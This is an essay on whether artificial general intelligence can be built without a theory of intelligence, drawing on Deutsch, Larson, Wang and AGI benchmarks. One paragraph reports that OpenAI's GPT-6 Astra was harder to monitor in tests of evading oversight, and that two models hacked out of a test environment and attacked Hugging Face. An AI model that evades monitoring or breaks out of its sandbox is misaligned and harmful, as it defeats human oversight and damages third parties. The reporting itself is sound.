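# Can artificial general intelligence be built without a theory of intelligence, and could one person supply the theory?

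## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do or learn the broad range of intellectual tasks people can. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about two questions. The first is whether AGI can be built without first having a theory of general intelligence. Such a theory would be a set of principles that explains what makes any system, human or machine, generally intelligent, and from which predictions or designs follow. The second is whether one person could produce that theory or it would take a research community.

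Some AI industry leaders now say that AGI is here. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched the company's GPT-6 Astra model and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used, agreed three days later (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*). Others say that nobody knows what intelligence is or why these systems work.

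Sometimes the same people say both. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego concluded that current language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) already amount to AGI. But one of them, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, said of such systems that "we do not understand why we were successful", according to Johnson, who described their work for the university.

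The two statements can both be true only if engineers can build AGI without a theory of intelligence. Anyone who thinks they can't must conclude that either the machines are not AGI or somebody already has the theory.

### Three claims about theory

"AI has no theory" is a common complaint, and it can mean any of three things:

- No viable theory of general intelligence exists now. A viable theory is one that is correct, specific enough to guide building or prediction, and much simpler than the systems it explains.
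- Nobody can build AGI until a viable theory exists. This is the necessity claim.
- Nobody can predict or steer AI without a viable theory.

Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose no theory exists, but engineers build AGI by trying many designs and keeping what works, and then manage it with tests and rules of thumb. Doctors treated pain with aspirin in much this way for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Only the first claim would then be true.

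The necessity claim can be true alone only if somebody already has a viable theory, building AGI depends on it, and the people who run the finished machine do not need it, as a driver can steer a car without knowing thermodynamics. The entrepreneur Peter Voss holds part of this position. In *All you need for Intelligence is... What?*, he argues that AI needs theory and that making language models ever larger leads nowhere. But he does not think the field has to wait for a discovery. He promotes his own approach, Cognitive AI, as one that starts from an understanding of human intelligence.

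Only the claim about prediction and steering would be true if engineers built AGI by trial and error, a theory came later, and nobody could have predicted the machines' behavior without that theory.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019), a founder of quantum computing, argues that an AGI would choose its own ideas and objectives, so nobody could prove from its starting state what it would never think, short of running it. If he is right, even a complete understanding of how to make an AGI would not give its makers such a proof. He also writes that a stream of rewards and punishments from outside would be "poison" to such a program, and that making an AGI is closer to raising a child than to any other programming task.

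Companies try to steer their models without a theory of intelligence. One method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of extending that method or adding others, such as watching the network's internal activity, Fried reports. In July 2026 the company had lost control of two other models during a test. The models hacked their way out of the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. So a company can build a system and fail to foresee what it will do. The incident does not show whether the remedy is a theory of intelligence or simply better security.

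### One theorist: a strong form and a weak form

The single-theorist claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, one person produces the whole theory, stating the principles and working out what follows from them, and others only have to check and use it. In the weak form, one person supplies the decisive idea, and others turn it into mathematics, test it, correct it and fill in what is missing.

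A theory with essential parts from several people would be a counterexample to the strong form. The weak form allows any number of helpers, but "decisive" is hard to define because in hindsight it is easy to credit almost any success to one person's idea. Under a stricter reading, an idea is decisive if the theory would fail without it and other competent people already knew how to do the remaining work.

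Both forms are about what one person *could* do, so a long list of lone theorists who failed cannot refute them, though it should lower confidence in them.

Whether AGI requires a theory is also independent of whether one person could supply it. One person might explain intelligence ten years after engineers had built AGI without the explanation, or AGI might require a theory that takes thousands of people to develop. A person could also produce the theory without being able to build the machine. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and a person who worked out the theory on paper might still need someone else's data centre to show that it was right.

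### What AGI means, and why people dispute it

The term AGI began among a small group of researchers who still aimed to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when much of the field thought the aim absurd. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes how its meaning has shifted since. Generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers only generality and concludes that AGI arrived years ago with language models. Many other people now use the term for a machine that is also better than humans, and some use it for one that is conscious.

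Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of artificial general intelligence by two criteria. The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important part of what humans can do. This gives eight combinations, and a machine can meet one and fail another. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", requires the system to do the tasks, and counts only human activity that earns money.

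The verdict on a machine depends heavily on the choice. The San Diego scholars look for increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge one another. Their first tier is adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which the scholars do not require because few humans achieve it. Language models had reached the first two tiers, which the scholars considered sufficient evidence.

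*A Definition of AGI*, published in 2025 by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, instead sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition and gives each a tenth of the score, so a system that entirely lacks one can score at most 90%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, but their scores show how a system can know a great deal and still fall far short when lasting memory, for instance, counts as much as knowledge. Google DeepMind grades systems by level. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that DeepMind's researchers put current systems at "emerging" AGI, below "competent" AGI, and that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years.

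Some critics reject the concept itself. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, published by Walker, the psychologist Steven Pinker called it incoherent. He described intelligence as a gadget that solves certain problems in certain environments and may fail in others. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that even humans are general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, who plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that a brain is general in a different sense, since it could learn anything computable (anything some program can work out in finite time) given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that real brains handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

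Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to keep mixing superhuman skills with subhuman ones. If so, there may be no single moment when a machine matches people. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra launch. That vagueness had practical consequences because the term had once been a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

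A single AGI built without a theory of intelligence would refute the necessity claim. Defenders could therefore protect the claim by defining AGI more strictly, and opponents could defeat it by using a looser definition. A fair test has to fix the definition before anyone examines the machines.

### Networks, parameters, training and benchmarks

The machines in question are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers, each layer passing its results on to the next. In a common version, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

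output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 4, the unit outputs 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Large language models have billions of them, and some have more than a trillion.

Those numbers come from training, an automatic process of trial and correction, and nobody enters them by hand. To train a language model, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and measures the error. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. Companies usually then train the network further to follow instructions, reason through problems and take actions.

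Engineers write the training program and choose the size and layout of the network, but they do not program its abilities directly. Training produces a very long list of numbers with no explanation of what any of them is for, so a company can own every part of a system and still be unable to explain why it works.

Researchers test a network's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Forlini reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and that OpenAI's previous best model scored 78.5%. Because Astra's score is perfect, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish it from a stronger system. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that researchers can yet safely judge intelligence from such scores. She argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that adequate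 methods for measuring machine cognition do not exist. As a warning, she cites a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from the people asking the questions.

### Theory, design and recipe

A design specifies the parts of one particular thing and how they fit together. A recipe lists steps that lead to a result. A theory explains why the steps work and lets people predict what will happen in cases nobody has tried. Bakers had good recipes for bread thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive.

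Much of the practice in AI has been trial and error. In *Do We Need A Theory of AI?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the physicist Adriano Barra describes how researchers try some number of units in the first layer of a network, ask how much larger the second should be, and keep adjusting until the network works. Barra wants a theory because this process wastes time and electricity. His complaint is weaker than the claim that AGI requires a theory. It implies that a theory would make building AI more efficient, which is compatible with AGI being built by trial and error.

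In the same article, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich asks for several theories. One would define what it means for a system to be intelligent, a second would explain which architectures and mechanisms produce intelligent systems, and a third would explain how such a system can operate successfully in a dangerous and open world. He thinks the field has some theories of the first two kinds but none of the third. The necessity claim is mostly about design, the subject of the second theory, while the claim about prediction and steering is closer to the third. Whether the partial theories he has in mind contradict the statement that no theory exists depends on how much a viable theory has to do.

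Historians or engineers can check how much the builders of steam engines, aeroplanes, the nuclear reactor and language models understood before each machine worked, so these cases bear on the necessity claim. For the single-theorist claim, the relevant cases are attempts by individuals and small groups to find the principles of intelligence, and the careers of famous lone theorists in other fields. These cases show what one person produced and where that person needed others.

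## What a viable theory of general intelligence would have to do

Someone who claims to have a theory of intelligence may have a definition, a measure, an explanation, or a building plan. A definition determines which things count as intelligent, and a measure gives each of them a score. An explanation identifies what causes intelligence, and a building plan lists what an engineer must do to produce it.

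Having one of these does not mean having the others. Doctors could define a fever and measure it with a thermometer long before anyone knew how the body raises its temperature. Bakers had recipes for bread before anyone could explain why it rose. Astronomers can explain eclipses without being able to cause one.

Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes between clear concepts, scientific understanding and reliable performance. Definitions of intelligence are easier to find than explanations of it. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, but a theory would still have to explain what makes one learner more efficient than another.

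### Wang's three criteria

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, sets out what a theory of intelligence should achieve in *Theories of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). The chapter appears in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, which he edited with Ben Goertzel. Such a theory is unusual because it must both describe existing minds and guide people who are building new ones. Wang's three criteria for it are correctness, concreteness and compactness.

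A correct theory of intelligence has to agree with the evidence, and the best evidence comes from people. If an ordinary person does not count as intelligent under a theory, Wang argues, the theory is about something else. But a theorist cannot just copy psychology, because psychologists who measure intelligence study how people differ and take for granted what nearly everyone can do, which is what AI researchers need to reproduce. For that reason, Wang thinks human IQ tests are unhelpful for judging computers. The theorist has to separate the features of intelligence from the features of being human, keeping few enough human features that a machine could qualify but enough to exclude ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

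A theory is concrete if an engineer could use it to build something. Wang rejects theories so vague that they fit any outcome, and also exact theories with a step that nobody can carry out. He faults AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, because no computer can run it. Human minds are intelligent physical systems, so he sees no reason to define intelligence as something no physical system can have. His standard is stricter than viability in one respect, because a theory that predicted how AI systems behave could be viable even if it didn't help anyone build them.

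A theory is compact if the rest of it follows from a few basic ideas. Wang values compactness because simple theories are easier to use, check and revise, not because he thinks they are more likely to be true. He compares the preference to that of a shopper who chooses the cheaper of two similar products without believing that cheap goods are better.

The three criteria are independent in principle, but researchers who pursue one often sacrifice another. A mathematician can get a compact theory by assuming a simplified world, but may end up describing something other than intelligence. A modeller who reproduces the brain in every detail gains accuracy but loses simplicity, and may never learn which details matter. Teams that design separate modules for memory, planning and perception have something to build, but Wang says such designs often look like "a grab bag of ideas", with no principle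 for settling conflicts between the parts.

He suggests thinking of a theory's overall quality as the product of its three scores, though nobody can yet measure them. A theory that scores 0.9 for correctness, 0.9 for compactness and 0.1 for concreteness would get 0.081, less than the 0.125 for a mediocre theory that scores 0.5 on each. Averaging would reverse the order, 0.63 to 0.5, because two high scores would make up for a very low one.

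### "Theoretical nihilism" and Wang's own definition

Wang accused the field of "theoretical nihilism". He wrote that researchers knew a theory of intelligence would be hard to find, so they borrowed theories made for other problems or relied on intuition, hoping that technical tricks would eventually solve the theoretical problem or let them avoid it. Some expected a good theory only at the end of the research. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, used "intelligence" as a name for the mental processes people do not yet understand, which makes a theory of it impossible by definition.

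Wang accepted that research could go ahead without a theory, but warned that it might run into dead ends. In their introduction to the book, Wang and Goertzel add that every AGI project rests on some idea of what intelligence is, even if its builders never state one. That may be true, but nobody can check an unstated idea against evidence or use it to guide a different project, so it would not be a viable theory.

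Wang proposes defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", and defends this definition in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. Knowledge is insufficient when a system's experience does not determine the answer to a question, and resources are insufficient when the system must answer before it can consider everything it knows. A program that sorts a list does not qualify as intelligent, because it has all the information it needs and never changes. A newborn baby can qualify even though it solves very few problems, because Wang's definition is based on the ability to learn, not the skills a system already has.

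He calls this a working definition, which states what a researcher intends to study rather than how people use the word. He judges working definitions by four requirements borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang's definition is simple and gives researchers a clear direction, but it is weak on exactness. Bacteria also adapt with little knowledge and few resources, and although Wang treats intelligence as a matter of degree, his definition includes no scale for measuring it.

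Any explanation or building plan has to come from the rest of Wang's work, which centres on a model called NARS. *The science of intelligence*, a section of his book on the subject, presents NARS as a single account of processes that other researchers study and reproduce separately. In his 2012 chapter, Wang acknowledged that no unified theory of intelligence was mature or convincing enough to be widely accepted.

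### Two more tests

A theory must also apply to machines with limited time and memory, a separate requirement based on Wang's concern with resources. Given unlimited time, a program that knew only the rules could play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation. Real players, human or machine, can examine only a tiny fraction of the continuations, so they need some way to pick the ones that matter. A theory that ignores these limits omits most of what makes intelligence hard to explain.

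This does not rule out idealized theories. Physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes, but they can also calculate the effect of friction. A theory of a mind with unlimited time and memory would pass if people could use it to work out what a machine loses as its time and memory shrink.

The other test is that a theory must predict something not already known. Wang's criteria do not require this. He considers a theory more correct when the available evidence supports it, so a theorist could do well by explaining old results without predicting new ones. That is too easy in AI, because companies have published scores for hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks, and anyone who tries enough formulas will find one that fits. The prediction must also be one that a rival theory would not make. Predicting that the next model will score higher is not enough, since everyone expects that.

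Explaining a known fact can also support a theory if the theory wasn't adjusted to fit it. Einstein won credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and his equations contained no number he could have adjusted to match it. AI theorists can rarely show the same, because they often develop their theories from the published results. They can remove the doubt by writing down a prediction and testing it on the next model, which usually comes out soon.

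*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) offers five predictions in a suitable form, each tied to a named family of benchmarks and to a result that would refute it.

### A worked example: scoring machines on a map of human abilities

The ten-part AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The hierarchy has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom.

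Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tasks from human tests for each of their ten components. To test long-term memory, for instance, an examiner might ask the system to summarize the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. The scheme specifies the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers.

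| Component (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

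The individual scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Engineers partly worked around this gap by letting models take in very long texts at once, so a user could supply the whole history again each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

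They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Adding up ten scores does not fit that comparison, because a sum lets strong parts make up for weak ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

average of order *p* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here the *s* values are the scores on *n* abilities, and a lower *p* penalizes imbalance more. For scores of 100 and 25, the ordinary average (*p* = 1) is 62.5, the geometric mean (the limit as *p* approaches 0) is 50, and the harmonic mean (*p* = −1) is 40. Fourati averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1. With the same ability scores, GPT-5 then gets 24% instead of 58%, and GPT-4 gets 7% instead of 27%. These results also depend on how zeros are handled. A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so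 Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%.

As a theory of general intelligence, the scheme has several gaps. There is good evidence that it describes how people differ, but that evidence does not show that a machine's abilities divide up in the same way. The scheme is also much less specific about what to build than about what to test. An engineer can learn from it that GPT-5 lacks long-term memory, but not how to add it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention one possibility, a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters, but this idea does not follow from the scheme. Finally, the scheme lists ten components without giving a smaller set of principles from which they could be derived.

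The scheme also fails the two further tests. Speed is one of its ten components, but the scheme doesn't relate the other nine to the time or memory a machine has. On prediction, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but they based that forecast on a list of unsolved engineering problems. Someone who divided abilities differently could have made the same forecast. The scheme does provide a definition and a useful measure, as they intended.

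Even a detailed measure has not settled whether AGI has arrived. Gary Marcus, who helped write the measure, objected that Jensen Huang's announcement of AGI came with "no evidence and no definitions". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus then argued from a different set of ten requirements, taken from a bet, and several of these look closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

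### Is there one thing to explain?

A theory of general intelligence may be impossible if general intelligence is not one thing. The main evidence that it is one thing is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. He proposed a single underlying quantity, *g*, to explain this. One number per person typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

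But *g* could be a summary with no single cause behind it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores could correlate because each test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. On that view, *g* is like a consumer price index, which summarizes prices without affecting them.

AI models show the same pattern, often more strongly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis, a search for hidden quantities that could account for correlations, in which one factor captured 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found about 66% in 2024. However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension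 scores correlated strongly with the number of parameters, which suggests that the general factor arises because larger models do better at most things. Size would then be a common cause of the scores, but that would not explain why it helps.

Newer models also beat older ones at most things, which is enough to make their scores correlate. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that one factor captured 90% of the variation in scores, and still captured 77% after he removed the trend over time. He then compared models released close together. One factor captured 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer takes the fall as a sign that companies' methods diverged and their models began to specialize, contrary to the idea of one fixed factor. But each group had only seven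 models, and no second factor passed his statistical test.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hid specialization. Once he subtracted it, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, as if models got better at one skill by getting worse at another. Much of this pattern follows from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative ones elsewhere. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with coding, are more informative.

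Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines a machine's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn from a stated mix, within a stated budget of computation, memory, time, practice and outside tools. Suppose machine A scores 0.9 on writing and 0.2 on planning, while machine B scores 0.6 on both. If 80% of the tasks are writing, A averages 0.76 and B 0.60. If 80% are planning, A averages 0.34 and B still averages 0.60. Without a task mix, the question of which machine is more general has no answer, and better data would not supply one. Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix can disqualify a machine as an AGI, and that no program can correctly decide for every possible machine whether it is an AGI.

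Bakshi goes further and lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi argues that no single advance in design can produce AGI, because none of these requirements reduces to another. If Bakshi is right, a compact theory of general intelligence cannot be achieved.

The best reply is that a theory needs one mechanism, not one quantity. Biologists cannot rank animals by fitness without naming an environment, yet natural selection explains how both polar bears and camels became suited to theirs. A theory of general intelligence could likewise take the task mix and the budget as inputs and explain how one learning process produces competence in each case. It could hold even if the general factor disappeared. Majumdar's proof rules out a perfect test for all machines, but researchers can still learn a great deal about a particular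 machine. A theorist may have to treat Bakshi's requirements separately, but an engineer might meet many of them with a single training process. This reply shows only that one theory could cover many abilities, and a theorist still has to identify the mechanism.

### A checklist for judging a proposed theory

1. Is it a definition, a measure, an explanation or a building plan? Only an explanation can be a viable theory, though it may come with the others.
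2. Does the evidence support it, and do ordinary people count as intelligent under it?
3. What could an engineer build, or an experimenter predict, with it that they could not without it?
4. Is it much simpler than the systems it explains, or is it a list of their parts?
5. Does it apply to machines with limited time and memory?
6. Which tasks does "general" cover, and would the conclusion change with a different mix?
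7. What did it predict before anyone knew the answer, and would a rival theory have predicted the same?

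## Deutsch and Larson: the argument that a discovery must come first

No theory of intelligence is generally accepted. David Deutsch and the computer scientist and writer Erik Larson conclude that AGI cannot be built until somebody finds one. Deutsch argues from physics and the philosophy of knowledge, and Larson mostly from logic, but they identify nearly the same missing ability, coming up with new explanations.

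### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch made his case in "Creative Blocks", an essay for the magazine Aeon. The Oxford Martin School (2012) has a shorter version. He first argues that AGI must be possible. Computers are universal, meaning that a computer with enough time and memory can be programmed to imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes. Brains are physical objects, so some program can do what a brain does. Deutsch regards this as a consequence of the known laws of physics, not a metaphor comparing minds to machines.

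Deutsch then argues that people create new explanations, which no program has done. They do this by guessing and then criticizing their guesses, an account he takes from Karl Popper, a philosopher of science who denied that anyone derives theories from observations. Deutsch gives little weight to self-awareness in the everyday sense, because a programmer could easily make a computer recognize itself in a mirror.

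Deutsch gives two examples in the full essay to show why he thinks ordinary programming cannot reach this ability. A programmer writing a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter can state in advance the right output for every input. Nobody can do that for a program that is supposed to explain dark matter, because anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already have discovered them. In the second example, Deutsch had seen thousands of dates, which had always begun with 19, yet he was not surprised when they began with 20, because he understood how calendars work. He denies that people get such understanding by extrapolating from what they have seen.

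Deutsch argues that nobody knows how people create explanations, so nobody can write a program that does it. Trying to create an AGI without first understanding in detail how it works, he wrote, is like "expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough" (quoted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine*, 2014). He considers the missing knowledge philosophical and does not expect it to come from computer science or brain research. Researchers could learn from Popper's philosophy what to look for, but it would not by itself give them the answer.

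Deutsch nevertheless thinks it "plausible that just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though that idea would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". He argues that humans create explanations and apes do not, so the instructions for doing it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

Deutsch's claim is about an idea, and he does not say how many people it would take to find it. The claim is consistent with the weak form of the single-theorist claim but does not establish it. The DNA argument also proves less than he suggests. Geneticists count about 35 million single-letter differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes. With four possible letters at each place, these could hold 70 million bits, or almost nine megabytes, which is more text than Shakespeare wrote. Most of the differences probably do nothing, so the relevant amount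 must be much smaller, but the argument does not show that it is as small as one idea. The differences also depend on everything a chimpanzee's brain already does, which nobody in 2012 knew how to program either.

Forty years earlier, John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had expected something similar. In 1972, in notes justifying continued funding from the US military's research agency, he wrote that "some major stroke of genius is required and possibly more than one". After that, human-level intelligence might take only a few years or many more discoveries, so he put the wait at between five and five hundred years. He offered little argument that a stroke of genius was needed, beyond saying that researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems, but he was careful not to infer much from this ignorance.

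### Larson's argument

Larson's version is in his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It depends on three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished in the nineteenth century. Suppose that a family's freezer leaks when the power fails:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. The freezer leaks whenever the power fails, and the power failed last night, so there is water on the kitchen floor. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.
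- **Induction** draws a rule from cases. The power has failed on six nights, and each time there was water on the floor the next morning, so power cuts probably always make the freezer leak.
- **Abduction** guesses the cause of a fact. There is water on the floor, and a power cut would explain it, so perhaps the power failed.

A burst pipe or a dog's overturned bowl would explain the water too, and the list of possible causes has no end. People somehow think of a few likely ones at once. Standard probability theory helps only after that. Bayes' theorem tells a reasoner how to revise the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E*:

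P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

If someone gives the power cut and the pipe a probability of 0.5 each and never thinks of the dog, then P(*H*) for the dog is in effect 0, and it stays 0 whatever the evidence. Deutsch made the same complaint in 2019, writing that this kind of updating can choose among existing guesses but cannot generate new ones.

Larson describes machine learning as induction on a huge scale. He says general intelligence needs abduction, which nobody knows how to program. In *The End of Science?*, the book's last chapter, he argues that there is no way to get from induction to abduction because the two are "provably distinct." He calls deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, a dead end, and says that AI cannot develop general intelligence without a fundamental discovery.

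Larson follows Norbert Wiener on where such a discovery would come from. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a manuscript written in the early 1950s and published in 1993, he complained about "megabuck" science, the expensive and centrally managed research that had grown out of the Second World War. New ideas, he wrote, begin in the minds of individual scientists. He thought an organization could replace a person whose task is narrow and well understood. But he compared expecting important new ideas from a mass of low-grade work, without a first-rate mind to select among the results, to expecting monkeys at typewriters to produce literature.

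Larson thinks AI companies have repeated the mistake. Nobody can tell in advance which new idea will be valuable, so the companies fund applications that already make money, and hardly anyone funds theory.

Wiener's remarks are an experienced scientist's opinion, and Larson draws more from them than they support. Wiener added that new ideas are most likely where there are many well-trained minds, so he was not recommending that geniuses work alone. In a newer essay, *5 More Mistakes About AI*, Larson gives MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory as an example of the small, innovative groups that big science has pushed aside. But that laboratory developed radar with government money and employed nearly 4,000 people at its peak. Even if Wiener was right about where ideas come from, his argument matters to the necessity claim only if AGI needs a new idea of this kind.

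### From "nobody understands it" to "nobody can build it"

Deutsch's premise about universal computers is his strongest. *Why no AGI?* (Conscious Entities, 2015) objected that no description of atoms could define a vehicle or a game, since almost anything can serve as either. That is true, but an AGI would not need such a definition any more than a brain does. A reader of the post added that simulated water never makes a computer wet. But simulated arithmetic is still arithmetic, and intelligence is more like arithmetic than water if what matters about it is the answers and plans it produces.

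If a computer can imitate any physical object, as Deutsch's premise holds, engineers could in principle copy a brain neuron by neuron and get an AGI without knowing what made it intelligent. They would need a theory of neurons, not a theory of intelligence. Nobody can do this today. Larson mocks the neuroscientist Henry Markram for hoping to build a brain with a billion euros and a supercomputer, and Markram's project did not produce one. But if copying a brain is possible in principle, Deutsch can conclude only that AGI cannot be built in practice without a theory of intelligence.

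Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how it worked. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting anywhere. He considers whether programmers could create an AGI by letting ape-like programs evolve in a virtual world. He does not say that this would fail, but his main objection is that success would probably involve vast suffering, which would make it the most immoral experiment in history.

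Deutsch also argued in "Creative Blocks" that selection requires a way to tell better candidates from worse ones. In his view, only a thinking judge can recognize thinking, so engineers would need an AGI in order to make one. But people can be the judges. Language models do not even need a judge for most of their training, because they learn from text that people wrote. Each correct next word came from someone who already had the ability the model is learning, so the text provides the standard.

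Deutsch wrote in 2019 that a program that fools its judges for longer is not necessarily any closer to being a person. Trial and error works when partial successes lead toward the goal, as slightly better eyes led to good ones. If thinking is all or nothing, improving a chatbot may not bring it any closer to thinking. Deutsch could be right that thinking is all or nothing, but that is a claim about how intelligence works, and his argument starts from the premise that nobody knows this.

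The skyscraper comparison has the same weakness. People understand flight well enough to know that making a building taller will not make it fly. Nobody understood intelligence well enough to rule out larger neural networks in the same way. It was still reasonable in 2012 to think the odds were low, since most things that people build without understanding them do not turn out to be intelligent. But that estimate should rise when the machines start to do things the pessimists did not expect.

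*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post that applies Deutsch's ideas to language models, concludes that AGI needs a breakthrough in philosophy because nobody can program an ability without understanding it. This reason is close to true if programming means writing out every step. But engineers who train a neural network do not write out the steps, and they can get an ability they could not have specified.

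The Conscious Entities post argued, for example, that no algorithm could recognize things. To apply a rule, a system must first recognize what the rule applies to, so recognition by rules would need further recognition, and so on forever. A reader replied that the chain could end in something hardwired, and a later comment suggested a neural network. Neural networks now recognize faces and animals in photographs, although nobody wrote down adequate rules for doing so. The post ends by raising the possibility that the practical work might come first and the high theory afterwards.

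Larson's argument fails because a system trained by induction can learn to do abduction, even if the two are distinct kinds of inference. For example, a medical case report describes a patient's symptoms and then names the disease. A network that has to predict the name will do better if it can work out which disease would cause those symptoms. Working that out is abduction, even if the training consisted entirely of generalizing from examples. Larson could reply that the network only repeats guesses that doctors have already made. Proving that induction and abduction have different logical forms would not settle whether he is right, but researchers can test his reply by giving the network unfamiliar cases.

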